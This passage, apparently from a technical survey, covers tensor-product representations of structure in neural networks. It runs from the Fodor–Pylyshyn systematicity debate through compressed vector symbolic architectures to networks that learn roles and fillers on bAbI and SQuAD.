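Whether a network is more than an implementation of a classical system therefore depends on how it processes its vectors. Smolensky thought a network should interpret a sentence by satisfying many soft constraints at once, instead of applying strict rules one after another. Parallel processing alone doesn't distinguish a network from a classical system, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow classical systems to perform many operations at once. The network that Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky built to turn sentences into formulas gives the same outputs as a Lisp program in fewer steps. This shows that a network can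 handle constituents, but it isn't evidence for limitivism over implementationalism.

Smolensky also doubted that words make the same contribution to every thought. He argued in 1988 that the representation of "coffee" depends on whether the coffee is in a can, on a tree or with a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this makes ordinary reasoning hard to explain. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different in each premise, it isn't clear why the conclusion follows. In the basic tensor-product representation, each filler has the same vector in every role. This avoids the difficulty, but it also means that the representation doesn't capture the effects of context that interested Smolensky.

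### Are the constituents really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that Smolensky has not escaped the dilemma. Their main objection, which Tetzlaff defends at length, is that the constituents of a tensor-product representation can't explain what the network does. When "A and B" is on a machine's tape, "A" is on the tape too, so it can affect what the machine does next. But when a network holds a tensor-product representation, the vectors for the constituents needn't be present anywhere, and absent vectors can't affect what the network does.

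The string "ab" shows what they mean. With the filler vectors (1, 0) for "a" and (0, 1) for "b", and the role vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), its table has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and neither matches the filler vector for "b". If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same table would represent "a" followed by an equal blend of "a" and "b". The activities of the units alone therefore don't determine which constituents the table has.

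Even so, a network can process the table in a way that depends on its constituents. Multiplying the table for "ab" by the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 1) gives a table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), which represents "ba". The same matrix swaps the letters of any other two-letter string, and no step of the multiplication extracts a letter.

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder drew a relevant distinction in 1990 between concatenative and functional compositionality. A code has concatenative compositionality if each whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It has functional compositionality if general, reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. Gödel numbering, a code from mathematical logic, is compositional only in the functional sense. If "a" counts as 1 and "c" as 3, the string "ca" becomes 2³ × 3¹ =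 24, and "ac" becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Factorising these numbers recovers the letters, although neither number contains them.

Tensor products also have functional compositionality. Van Gelder held that classical systems require concatenation, so on his account a network can have constituents and process them systematically without implementing a classical system.

Smolensky replied to Fodor and McLaughlin at length in 1995. He suggested that the constituents of a vector might be like the notes of a chord, which reach the ear as one complex wave but can still be told apart by a listener. Tetzlaff objects that sound waves pass through each other unchanged, so every note really is present in the chord. But one can split a vector into a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and many of those vectors mean nothing.

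Smolensky's other answer was that symbolic structure can explain a network's behaviour without causing it. On this account, the symbols describe what the network computes, while its activities and connections cause the behaviour. Fodor (1997) rejected this as well in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

Fodor and McLaughlin require constituents to be physically present. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each column of the table is a copy of one letter, so the letters meet this requirement. But Smolensky had shown that networks of linear units behave in essentially the same way whichever role vectors they use, provided that the weights change to match. Two networks could therefore always give the same answers, yet on Fodor and McLaughlin's view only one of them would have constituents that cause those answers. They can accept this, because they care about how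 a mind produces its behaviour as well as what it does. But then their objection places no limit on what such networks can do.

Experiments can test whether information about roles affects behaviour. When McCoy and colleagues edited a language model's vectors to move an adjective from the subject to the object, the model's behaviour changed accordingly. This doesn't settle the philosophical question because, as Tetzlaff points out, something can carry information about constituents without containing them.

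### Does anything guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin also object that nothing in Smolensky's theory makes systematicity necessary. A designer can wire a network to represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but can also use the same kinds of units and connections to build a network that represents only one of them. Tetzlaff says that classical systems are systematic by default, whereas networks have to be designed to be systematic.

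Classical systems don't seem to guarantee systematicity, however. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation assumes that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A symbol system could instead have one category for subjects, containing only "John", and another for objects, containing only "the girl". Its sentences would still have parts and its rules would still depend on how those parts were arranged, but it could form "John loves the girl" and not the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never treat the noun phrases in the two positions as having different internal structures, but this is a finding about children and doesn't follow from the definition of a classical system.

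The tensor-product explanation must similarly assume that the network can bind any of its fillers to any of its roles. Systematicity then follows just as it does from a grammar with a single category of noun phrase, so the two theories explain it about equally well.

A trained network may not satisfy the assumption, though. The networks that Kim and Linzen tested on COGS often failed when familiar words or phrases appeared in new roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected gaps of this kind. Showing that a network could be systematic doesn't explain how learning would make it so, and their request for a mechanism remains unanswered for networks that must learn their own representations.

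### What remains of the dilemma

The first step of the argument, that thought is systematic, holds at least roughly. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic languages are, and they treat idioms such as "kick the bucket" as exceptions. It is also reasonable to ask for an explanation of systematicity, and shared parts remain the best one available. But the argument wrongly assumes that networks can't have such parts unless each part is a separate physical piece of the whole.

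Whether a network with constituents thereby implements a symbol system depends on what counts as a symbol system. If constituents must be physically present whenever the whole is, tensor products with distributed roles are an alternative to classical systems. Some defenders of symbols drop this requirement and ask only for structured representations and processes that respect the structure. By that standard, tensor products implement a symbol system, though possibly in a new and interesting way. Under either definition, a network can represent structured thought, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do so by implementing a classical system.

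Few people changed sides. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991), judged that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the counterexamples from Smolensky and van Gelder do not refute their conclusion. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded the point in print. McLaughlin still defended the dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

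Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an older argument, which they set aside because connectionists didn't accept its premise. They think people's knowledge of language covers sentences of any length, and that people fail on long ones only because memory and attention run out. A Turing machine can get more tape without changing its program, but giving a network more memory means adding units and connections, which changes the network itself. Smolensky's matrix for trees of unlimited depth partly meets this objection, because each further level repeats the same finite block of weights. But the network still needs units to hold the deeper trees, and their number multiplies with each level.

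## How large does the representation grow, and what do compressed versions lose?

If filler vectors have F entries and role vectors have R, a tensor-product representation takes F × R numbers, however many bindings it holds. Each level of nesting in a tree multiplies this by R, so an element at depth k takes F × Rᵏ numbers.

### The cost of depth

If a binary tree has ten-entry fillers and two-entry vectors for the left and right branches, the root takes 10 numbers, depth one takes 20 and depth two takes 40. Depth ten takes 10,240, and all the depths up to ten take 20,470 in total. A tree of that depth has up to 2,047 positions, so the representation uses ten numbers per position, the same as reserving a separate slot for each one. Like the slots, the tensor product needs room for every position a tree might use, even though a binary tree for a 20-word sentence has only 39 nodes. Allowing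 for depth 20 raises the total to about 21 million numbers.

Longer role vectors make the representation much larger. If R is 10, depth five alone takes 10 × 10⁵ numbers, or a million, while separate slots for the 32 positions a binary tree has at that depth would take 320. A structure with ten relations, such as agent, patient and instrument, does need ten entries per role vector, because its ten role vectors must be independent. It has 100,000 positions at depth five, so a million numbers is again ten per position. Using the same units for every depth also makes the representation larger, because it requires a third role vector for binary trees. Trees of depth ten then take 10 × 3¹⁰ numbers, or about 590,000.

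### Holographic reduced representations

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) avoids this growth by binding two vectors of n entries into a third vector of n entries. The result can be a filler in a larger structure, and that structure a filler in another, without the vectors getting longer. Gayler coined the name in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* for a family of such schemes, all descended from Smolensky's tensor-product scheme.

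Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds vectors by circular convolution, an operation from signal processing that amounts to adding up the entries of the outer product in groups. For the filler (1, 3, 2) and the role (2, 1, −1), the outer product is

| × | 2 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **3** | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Each group is a diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right and wraps around at the edge of the table. The diagonal through the top left corner sums to 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, the next to 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, and the last to −1 + 3 + 4 = 6. The binding is therefore (1, 5, 6), three numbers instead of nine.

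Unbinding reverses the order of the role's entries after the first, which gives (2, −1, 1), and convolves this with the binding to get (1, 15, 8). Dividing by the role's inner product with itself, 6, gives about (0.2, 2.5, 1.3), which resembles the filler but isn't equal to it. Before the division, each entry is six times the corresponding filler entry minus the other two filler entries, and the subtracted entries are the error.

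With random vectors, the error from a single pair is about as large as the filler, however many entries the vectors have. But the error points in a random direction, so in vectors with many entries it is nearly orthogonal to any particular item, and the correct filler can still be identified. Each additional pair in the sum adds about the same amount of noise.

Some roles cause no error of their own. Binding the same filler, (1, 3, 2), to the role (2, 2, −1) gives (3, 6, 9), and unbinding gives (9, 27, 18), which is exactly nine times the filler. Plate calls such role vectors unitary when they are scaled to length 1. Most other vectors also have an exact inverse, but Plate advises against using it because it amplifies the noise from the other pairs in the sum.

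Convolution also loses the order of nesting, since convolving r₀ with r₁ gives the same vector as convolving r₁ with r₀. The left child of the right branch and the right child of the left branch therefore have the same role. Plate avoids this by shuffling the entries of the two vectors in different fixed ways before convolving them.

### Multiplying entry by entry

Gayler's scheme, called multiply-add-permute, binds with the Hadamard product, which keeps only the diagonal of the outer product. Its vectors contain only 1 and −1. Multiplying the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) by the role (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying by the role again restores the filler, because every entry of the role squares to 1. The TP-Transformer uses the same product inside attention.

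For two pairs, multiplying the sum f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ by r₁ gives f₁ plus a noise term, f₂r₂r₁. If the vectors are random and have 1,000 entries, the result has an inner product of about 1,000 with f₁ but typically about 45 in magnitude with an unrelated item.

Because each vector is its own inverse, binding with the same role twice cancels out. A word in the left child of the left branch would have the role r₀r₀, which is a vector of ones, so it would be indistinguishable from a word at the root. Gayler prevents this by permuting the entries in a fixed way before binding again.

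Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of 0s and 1s. Binding two vectors puts a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and binding the result with one of them again recovers the other. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns this operation into Gayler's multiplication. To combine several bindings, Kanerva takes a majority vote at each position, which keeps the entries binary but discards more information than a sum.

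Gayler also describes an ambiguity that occurs with or without compression. Binding "little" to "star" and "red" to "star" and adding the results gives the same vector as binding "little + red" to "star", so a little star and a separate red star have the same representation as one star that is both little and red. Ordinary tensor-product representations have this problem because the outer product is linear in each factor. Gayler solves it by giving each object an identity vector, made by shuffling the object's description, and binding the description to that vector.

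### Clean-up memory

Because unbinding returns a noisy vector, a VSA usually needs a clean-up memory, a separate store of every item the system can produce. The memory compares the noisy vector with each stored item and returns the closest, or returns no match if none is close enough. Plate's simulations kept the items in a list and searched for the one with the largest inner product with the noisy vector.

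Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" in 512 numbers and extracted the agent. The result had an inner product of 0.62 with "Mark", 0.47 with "John" and 0.41 with "Paul". The wrong names scored fairly high because Plate had built all three name vectors partly from a shared vector for "person". When the same sentence was nested inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", extracting the eater directly gave 0.27 for "Mark" and 0.23 for "Paul", a margin of only 0.04. Cleaning up the inner sentence before extracting its agent restored the wider margin but required an extra search. Extracting the object of "John ate", which has no object, gave no score above 0.07.

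The vectors can be so noisy because the clean-up memory supplies most of the information. A vector of 512 numbers only has to identify which six of the 1,024 known vectors are present in three pairs. Identifying one item takes ten bits, so three pairs take slightly less than 60 bits, which Plate reckons 512 numbers can hold comfortably. They couldn't hold six arbitrary vectors of 512 entries each.

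Clean-up memory works for a fixed vocabulary of words. Phrases are harder because the system can clean up a phrase only if the memory already contains it. Plate therefore adds each new phrase to the memory as the system builds it. Exact unbinding from an uncompressed tensor product doesn't require this memory.

### Every VSA compresses a tensor product

Convolution and the Hadamard product both reduce the n² entries of the outer product to n by a fixed linear rule. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, proves that any binding operation compatible with addition and scaling must be the tensor product followed by one particular linear map. Such an operation is linear in each of the vectors it binds, so the result follows from a standard theorem of algebra. Because the map is linear, applying it to the sum of the pairs' tensor products gives the same result as applying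 it to each one and then adding. A holographic reduced representation is therefore a compressed copy of a whole tensor-product representation, and so is a spatter code written with 1 and −1, before the majority vote.

Qiu shows that any query on the compressed vector that respects addition has an equivalent query on the full tensor product that gives the same answer, so compression never adds an ability.

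A compressed scheme that returns only d numbers loses error-free unbinding. With d fillers and d roles there are d² possible pairs, and error-free unbinding requires the vectors for these pairs to be linearly independent, which takes d² dimensions. Qiu also states that error-free unbinding requires orthogonal vectors, but this is too strong, since Smolensky's unbinding vectors work for any linearly independent roles.

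### How much a fixed-size vector can hold

Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, searched for the binding rule that recovers fillers with the least error. They considered every rule in which each number in the memory is a weighted sum of products of one filler entry and one role entry, a class that includes both convolution and the full tensor product. They measured the squared error in the recovered filler on a scale where 1 means that the noise is as strong as the filler.

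For a single pair of random vectors, convolution has an error of 1/2 when the answer is scaled to minimise the error. On the same test, the Hadamard product has an error of 2/3, though it would have none if the entries were 1 and −1. When Hiratani and Sompolinsky optimised the weights numerically, the error settled at 1/5, and the weights had a hidden structure of eight-by-eight blocks. These blocks correspond to multiplication of octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. Octonion multiplication can be undone exactly apart from a change of scale, and no algebra of this kind exists in more than eight dimensions. Longer vectors must therefore be split into blocks of eight, each with its own error of scale.

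The advantage shrinks as the number of pairs grows. For L pairs of vectors with N entries and a memory of M numbers, Hiratani and Sompolinsky prove that any rule that returns the filler at full strength has an error of at least about L × N/M, plus a constant. When the memory is the same size as one filler (M = N), the error is about L. It is L − 3/4 for octonion binding and slightly more than L for convolution. With two or more pairs, the noise is stronger than the filler under both rules, and only a clean-up memory can recover the filler. With many pairs, even a rule with randomly chosen weights does as well as the others.

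A larger memory reduces the error. Storing ten pairs of 128-entry vectors gives an error of about 10 in a memory of 128 numbers, but less than 0.1 in the full tensor product of 16,384 numbers. A designer can choose any size in between. The bound applies to methods that unbind with the role alone, so Smolensky's exact unbinding, which uses knowledge of all the other roles, can have an error below it.

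Octonion binding may still matter for models of the brain, since people seem to hold fewer than ten items in working memory. Hiratani and Sompolinsky found that with so few items, octonion binding made fewer mistakes than convolution, even with a clean-up memory.

### Hashing the positions in a tree

The other way to save space is to keep the tensor product but use shorter role vectors. In *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*, Haley and Smolensky (2020) give every position in a tree a random vector of fixed length. There can be far more positions than dimensions, because long random vectors are nearly orthogonal and only the positions a given tree fills cause crosstalk.

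Storing a random vector for every possible position would be impossible, so a program generates each one as needed. It writes the path from the position to the root as a string of bits, feeds the string to a cryptographic hash function, and converts the output into a unit vector. The hash function turns even very similar strings into unrelated sequences, but the same path always produces the same vector.

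Haley and Smolensky tested a compressed representation on about 35,000 parse trees of English sentences. With 200 entries per role and 150 per filler, or 30,000 numbers in all, they reconstructed trees of up to about 150 nodes with an error below 1%. An exact representation would have needed 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ numbers, because it allows for 98 children at every node, the most any node in the data had. The saving would still be large on any reasonable count.

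Trees were harder to rebuild than lists. For random lists, the error stayed below 1% with up to about twice as many bindings as role dimensions, but for trees the limit was only 0.7 to 1 times as many. To rebuild a tree, the program has to determine from each label whether the node has children and whether it is the last of its siblings. If it gets either wrong, it can skip a whole branch or search one that doesn't exist.

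Hashing also loses two advantages of Smolensky's earlier trees. Neighbouring positions no longer have similar vectors, and positions within a branch no longer share the common factor that let a single matrix extract the whole branch.

### Subspace carving

Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, give up unbinding altogether. They argue that a system with a clean-up memory has to search its vocabulary anyway, so it might as well test whether each item is stored in the representation. Their method, orthogonal subspace carving, performs this test with little computation.

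Each filler consists of p vectors of d entries, where p is usually two or three. A filler's context is the list of all the roles that apply to it, such as "subject" and "sentence 5". A program hashes the context into k random orthogonal directions. Binding removes the components along those directions from each of the filler's vectors, rescales the remainders to length 1 and takes their tensor product. The product always has dᵖ entries, however many roles the context contains, so deeper nesting takes no extra space. To query a context, the program binds every item in the vocabulary to it in the same way and picks the item whose bound result has the largest inner product with the memory.

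Pence and colleagues compared the method with 14 VSAs. For 10,000 bindings they used only the strongest of these, HLB, which also multiplies vectors entry by entry:

| Method | Bindings | Numbers in the memory | Total with vocabulary | Correct fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best VSA | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 million | 13.2% |
| Best VSA | 1,000 | 8,100 | 8.1 million | 35.9% |
| Carving, d = 200, p = 2 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.44 million | 99.8% |
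| HLB | 10,000 | 343,000 | 3.4 billion | 97.2% |
| Carving, d = 80, p = 3 | 10,000 | 512,000 | 2.9 million | 99.9% |

Carving needs a larger memory than the VSAs in the table. Pence and colleagues found that VSAs hold slightly more than carving at equal memory size, as expected if capacity depends mainly on memory size. Carving saves space in the vocabulary. In a VSA every item is as long as the memory, so 10,000 items of 343,000 entries take 3.4 billion numbers. With carving, an item needs only p × d entries, or 240 in the last row. This saving matters less if the vocabulary vectors are random, because a program could regenerate them from a seed, as it does with the contexts, and trade storage for computing time.

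Carving is modestly smaller than an ordinary tensor-product representation with one role per filler. To get 99% of fillers right, the two methods need about the same total count of numbers for 50 bindings, but for 10,000 bindings carving needs 2.7 million and the tensor product needs 6.9 million. The gap would widen quickly with deeper nesting, because only the tensor product grows with depth.

Carving separates contexts less cleanly than orthogonal roles do. If two contexts each remove k random directions out of d from the same vector, the two results have a cosine similarity of about 1 − k/d. When p is 2 and each context removes half the directions, "cats as subject" and "cats as object" therefore have an inner product of about 0.25. Contexts have to remove a large share of each filler to keep its bindings apart, and the removed part cannot be recovered.

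The argument that exact unbinding is unnecessary also depends on the system being able to list every possible answer. A parser with a fixed set of words and labels can do this, but a network has no such list to search if it must retrieve a new phrase or pass a retrieved vector straight to its next layer.

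## Can a network learn the roles and fillers for itself?

In Smolensky's 1990 theory, a designer has to choose the roles and fillers, even when a network learns some of the vectors. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers first applied tensor products to question answering with hand-designed encodings, then built networks that learned the vectors from examples.

### Reasoning with hand-made vectors

Much of this work used bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A program simulates a small world, like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program describes the events in short sentences and asks questions about them, using a vocabulary of about 150 words. Each task tests one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a route. Weston and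 colleagues used artificial text so that a failure would show which skill a system lacked.

Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, solved these tasks almost perfectly with tensor products and no learned vectors. They gave every person, object and place a vector of length 1, with different vectors close to orthogonal. Each sentence then becomes the outer product of a thing and whatever contains or holds it. With m for Mary, f for the football, k for the kitchen and g for the garden, one story runs as follows:

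| Event | Fact | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen | Mary is in the kitchen | mkᵀ |
| Mary picks up the football | The football is with Mary | fmᵀ |
| Mary goes to the garden | Mary is in the garden | mgᵀ |
| Mary drops the football | The football is in the garden | fgᵀ |
| Mary returns to the kitchen | Mary is in the kitchen | mkᵀ |

Suppose the question "Where is the football?" comes after the third event. The program multiplies each stored table by fᵀ from the left. For the second table this gives fᵀfmᵀ = mᵀ, and for the others it gives a result close to zero, so the football is with Mary. Because Mary is a person and not a place, the program repeats the search with mᵀ and takes the most recent result, gᵀ, which stands for the garden.

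When Mary drops the football, the program has to work out where it lands. It multiplies the table for "the football is with Mary" by the one for "Mary is in the garden":

(fmᵀ)(mgᵀ) = f(mᵀm)gᵀ = fgᵀ

Matrix multiplication has combined two facts into a third, that the football is in the garden. The football now has its own location, so it stays there when Mary leaves.

This system keeps each fact in a separate slot, in order. Smolensky and colleagues instead add all the facts into one sum. They translated two rules of logic into tensor operations. The first is that if a thing is with a person and the person is in a place, the thing is in that place. The second is that things stay where they are from one moment to the next.

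Finding a route requires a different encoding, because north and east don't form a single chain. Lee and colleagues represent directions as matrices. If the garden is south of the office and the office is south of the bedroom, then g = So and o = Sb, where S is the matrix for "south". The matrix for "north", N, is the inverse of S, so b = NNg, and the route from the garden to the bedroom is north twice.

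The system got every test question right in 18 of the 20 tasks and at least 99.5% in the other two, where some of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong official answers. The best networks trained on 1,000 examples had scored 36% on routes and 72% on relative positions. But the system relied on a standard parser to analyse the sentences and on people to decide how to encode each kind of task. The result therefore shows that tensor products can express the reasoning in bAbI, but not whether a network could learn to do it. Lee and colleagues also warned against judging networks by bAbI alone, since nearly all the tasks needed only one simple kind of chain.

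### Learning which role each word has

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, trained a network to assign fillers and roles without help. They used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, a system has to mark the words in a passage that answer it. They took a strong existing system, BiDAF, and replaced one layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, the standard recurrent design of the time, with a layer that bound a filler to a role for every word.

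The layer has 100 filler vectors and 20 role vectors, with ten entries each. They have no meaning at the start, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network to improve its answers. For each word, the layer computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every filler and every role, based on the word itself and the binding for the previous word. If the weights are aᵢ for the fillers sᵢ and cⱼ for the roles rⱼ, the word's representation is

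v = (Σ aᵢsᵢ)(Σ cⱼrⱼ)ᵀ

This is soft selection. Choosing one filler outright would be a sudden switch, and gradient-based training, which improves a network through many tiny adjustments, needs the output to change smoothly. To keep the choice nearly discrete anyway, Palangi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

The first part of the penalty is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1, and the second part is zero only if the squared weights add up to 1. Both are zero when exactly one filler has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. The same penalty applies to the roles.

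The network answered 66.6% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 67.1% for BiDAF. On a separate validation set, it scored one point higher than BiDAF. Binding therefore made little difference to accuracy. Palangi and colleagues had hoped for no more than that, because their aim was a network that people could interpret.

Several of the learned roles correspond to grammar, although nobody had given the network any grammatical labels. Of the words that strongly selected role 9, 96% were determiners such as "the" and "a". Role 17 went mostly to verbs and adjectives (82%), but only 4% of verbs selected it. Role 6 seemed to mark subjects. It was strong for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only one of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 of "them". This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "he" and "him" are different words, and a role that depended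 only on the word would produce the same pattern.

Words that keep the same form in different roles provide better evidence. SQuAD has many questions about the television series *Doctor Who*, and a widely used grammatical tagger mistook the "Who" in the name for a question word all 167 times. The network gave its role for question phrases, such as "how many teams", to all 30 uses of "who" as a question word in these sentences, but to only 19% of the uses in the name. The role therefore depends on context as well as on the word.

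The fillers grouped words less neatly. One covered occupations such as "composer" and "mathematician", but also "how" and "strict". Another covered every "March" and "June" but no "May" or "September", and some had no recognisable theme. Palangi and colleagues also interpreted a smaller network than the one they scored, which had 600 fillers and 100 roles. Each word had a single binding, so their results don't show whether a network can store a whole sentence as a sum of bindings and recover the words from it.

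### Learning to unbind

A network can use unbinding to generate a sentence one word at a time. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes one that writes captions for photographs. At each step, one LSTM produces a matrix S, meant to represent the caption, and another produces a vector u, meant to unbind the next word's role. The product Su determines the word. The design allows S to become a sum of bindings during training but doesn't require it.

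Huang and colleagues sorted the network's unbinding vectors into ten clusters. One cluster produced the first word of every caption they inspected, and another produced the second. The other clusters depended more on grammar. For example, one produced 88% nouns and another produced 91% prepositions. The roles thus seem to be positional at the start of the caption and grammatical afterwards. But any network that writes grammatical captions has to predict what kind of word comes next, so these clusters don't establish that S is a tensor-product representation, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have proved it.

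*Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes a successor that also keeps a running sum of bindings for the words it has already written. It computes a set of weights from this sum and the state of an LSTM, and uses them to mix the columns of a fixed matrix into the next unbinding vector u. It then obtains the next filler f = Su, treats u as the role vector too, and adds fuᵀ to the running sum. Using one vector for both purposes is exact only if the roles are orthogonal. The roles here can't be exactly orthogonal, because the matrix has orthogonal columns and the weights are all positive, so any two mixtures have a positive inner product.

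Huang and colleagues tested the system in three ways:

| Task | Measure | Attentive Tensor Product Learning | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Overlap with human captions (BLEU-4) | 0.335 | 0.330 |
| Parts of speech | Accuracy | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Sentence trees | F1 score | 90.8 | 92.1 |

For the last two tasks, they first trained the network to reproduce its input sentences, without any grammatical labels, and then passed its unbinding vectors to a second network trained with such labels. The second network labeled parts of speech well, but it also received the words themselves, so we can't tell from its score how much the unbinding vectors contributed. It did worse than the rival on sentence trees. Its score rose to 96.5 when it was given the correct division into phrases, but the rival had to find the phrases itself. The vectors appear to carry information about grammatical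 categories, but the evidence that they capture how phrases nest is weak.

### A third-order memory

Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, went furthest towards a full tensor-product memory that learns. Their network, TPR-RNN, reads a bAbI story sentence by sentence and stores what it has read in a three-dimensional array, F. Each fact is a tensor product of three vectors, for an entity, a relation and another entity, and F is the sum of these products. "Mary is in the kitchen" could be Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen. In a network that learns one task, F has 15 × 10 × 15 = 2,250 numbers.

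TPR-RNN reads a sentence by multiplying each word's vector entry by entry (the Hadamard product) with a learned vector for the word's position, and adding the results. This is a compressed form of role-filler binding, with positions as roles and the Hadamard product in place of the tensor product. Five small feed-forward networks then convert the sum into two entity vectors, e₁ and e₂, and three relation vectors, r₁, r₂ and r₃. These networks replace the designer and the parser of the earlier system.

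Write F(e, r) for the vector that results from unbinding entity e and relation r from the memory. Each sentence triggers three operations:

| Operation | Retrieves | Adds to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Write | w = F(e₁, r₁) | e₁ ⊗ r₁ ⊗ (e₂ − w) |
| Move | m = F(e₁, r₂) | e₁ ⊗ r₂ ⊗ (w − m) |
| Backlink | b = F(e₂, r₃) | e₂ ⊗ r₃ ⊗ (e₁ − b) |

Suppose the memory contains Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen, and the next sentence is "Mary went to the garden". The write operation retrieves the kitchen as Mary's current location, subtracts the old fact and adds Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ garden. Without the subtraction, a later question about Mary's location would return the sum of the vectors for both places. The move operation saves the old location under a different relation, such as "was previously at", and removes whatever that relation held before. The backlink stores the new fact in reverse, as garden ⊗ contains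 ⊗ Mary, so that the network can look up either where Mary is or who is in the garden.

The write operation is the Widrow-Hoff rule with a step size of one. A single step replaces the old value exactly if the entity and relation vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to the others in use. The architecture does not guarantee this, so the network has to learn suitable vectors.

A question supplies one entity, n, and three relations, l₁, l₂ and l₃. The network looks up i₁ = F(n, l₁), then i₂ = F(i₁, l₂), then i₃ = F(i₂, l₃), and rescales each result before using it. It computes its answer from the sum of the three results. For "Where is the football?", the first lookup could lead from the football to Mary and the second from Mary to the garden. Lee and colleagues programmed this chain by hand, whereas TPR-RNN has to learn it from the correct answers, without labels marking the relevant sentences.

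### How well it worked

Schlag and Schmidhuber trained each network on all 20 tasks at once, using 10,000 examples per task, and compared the results with published results for other networks with memories. A task counts as failed if the error is above 5%.

| Network | Average error | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable neural computer | 12.8% | 8.2 |
| Recurrent entity network | 9.7% | 5.0 |
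| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 6.4% | 4.1 |
| TPR-RNN | 1.3% | 0.9 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the differentiable neural computer, which reads individual words and has to infer which ones belong to the same sentence.

The learned vectors were partly what a designer would have chosen. In a network trained on one task, the first entity vector had four nearly orthogonal values, one for each person, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The first relation vector fell into three looser groups, for going somewhere, picking something up and putting it down. The second entity vector separated places less cleanly, with the kitchen and the bathroom sharing one direction and the garden and the hallway another. In the network trained on all the tasks, the first entity vector instead grouped sentences by place or object, so Mary going to the kitchen was close to Jason going to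 the kitchen. The second entity vector tended to identify the person.

The three operations also mattered less than their design suggests. Networks with only the write operation still solved 12 of the 20 tasks, and adding the backlink raised that to 19. This surprised Schlag and Schmidhuber, because some of these tasks seem to need more steps than writing allows. The networks evidently learned other ways to use the memory. The story about Mary and the garden is therefore one possible interpretation of the formulas, and a trained network may work differently.

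To test compositional generalisation, Schlag and Schmidhuber added five new names to eight tasks that had all used the same four. Alex appeared in training stories from all eight tasks, Glenn from six, Jordan from four, Mike from two and Logan from only one. The test covered all 40 combinations of new name and task. A network that keeps people separate from relations should be able to count what Logan is carrying even if it has only learned to count what other people carry. Schlag and Schmidhuber report high accuracy on the combinations missing from training, and better generalisation than an earlier leading network.

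This result bears most directly on the promise of tensor products, but the test was lenient. Only 20% of the generated stories had the new name in the question, so a network that got all of those questions wrong could still have scored 80% by answering the others. The names were also familiar from at least one task. That is fair for a test of new combinations, but it means the network never had to form a vector for an entirely unfamiliar name.

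### What held these networks back

These systems showed that training on a task can produce usable role and filler vectors. Their designers still had to specify the operations and either the number of roles or the number of relations per fact. On natural text, such as SQuAD and the captions, the networks used only part of the theory and scored close to similar networks without it. The large gains came on bAbI, where Lee and colleagues had already shown that simple chains of facts are nearly enough to solve the tasks.

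Training was also unreliable. TPR-RNN multiplies learned vectors by a memory made of learned vectors, so its values can explode or vanish as the story goes on. When they exploded in the first few steps, Schlag and Schmidhuber restarted training with new random weights. On route finding, some runs reached perfect accuracy and others got stuck, and the average error was 12.6%. The method also needs a lot of computer memory, because training must store the values from every step, including the whole array.

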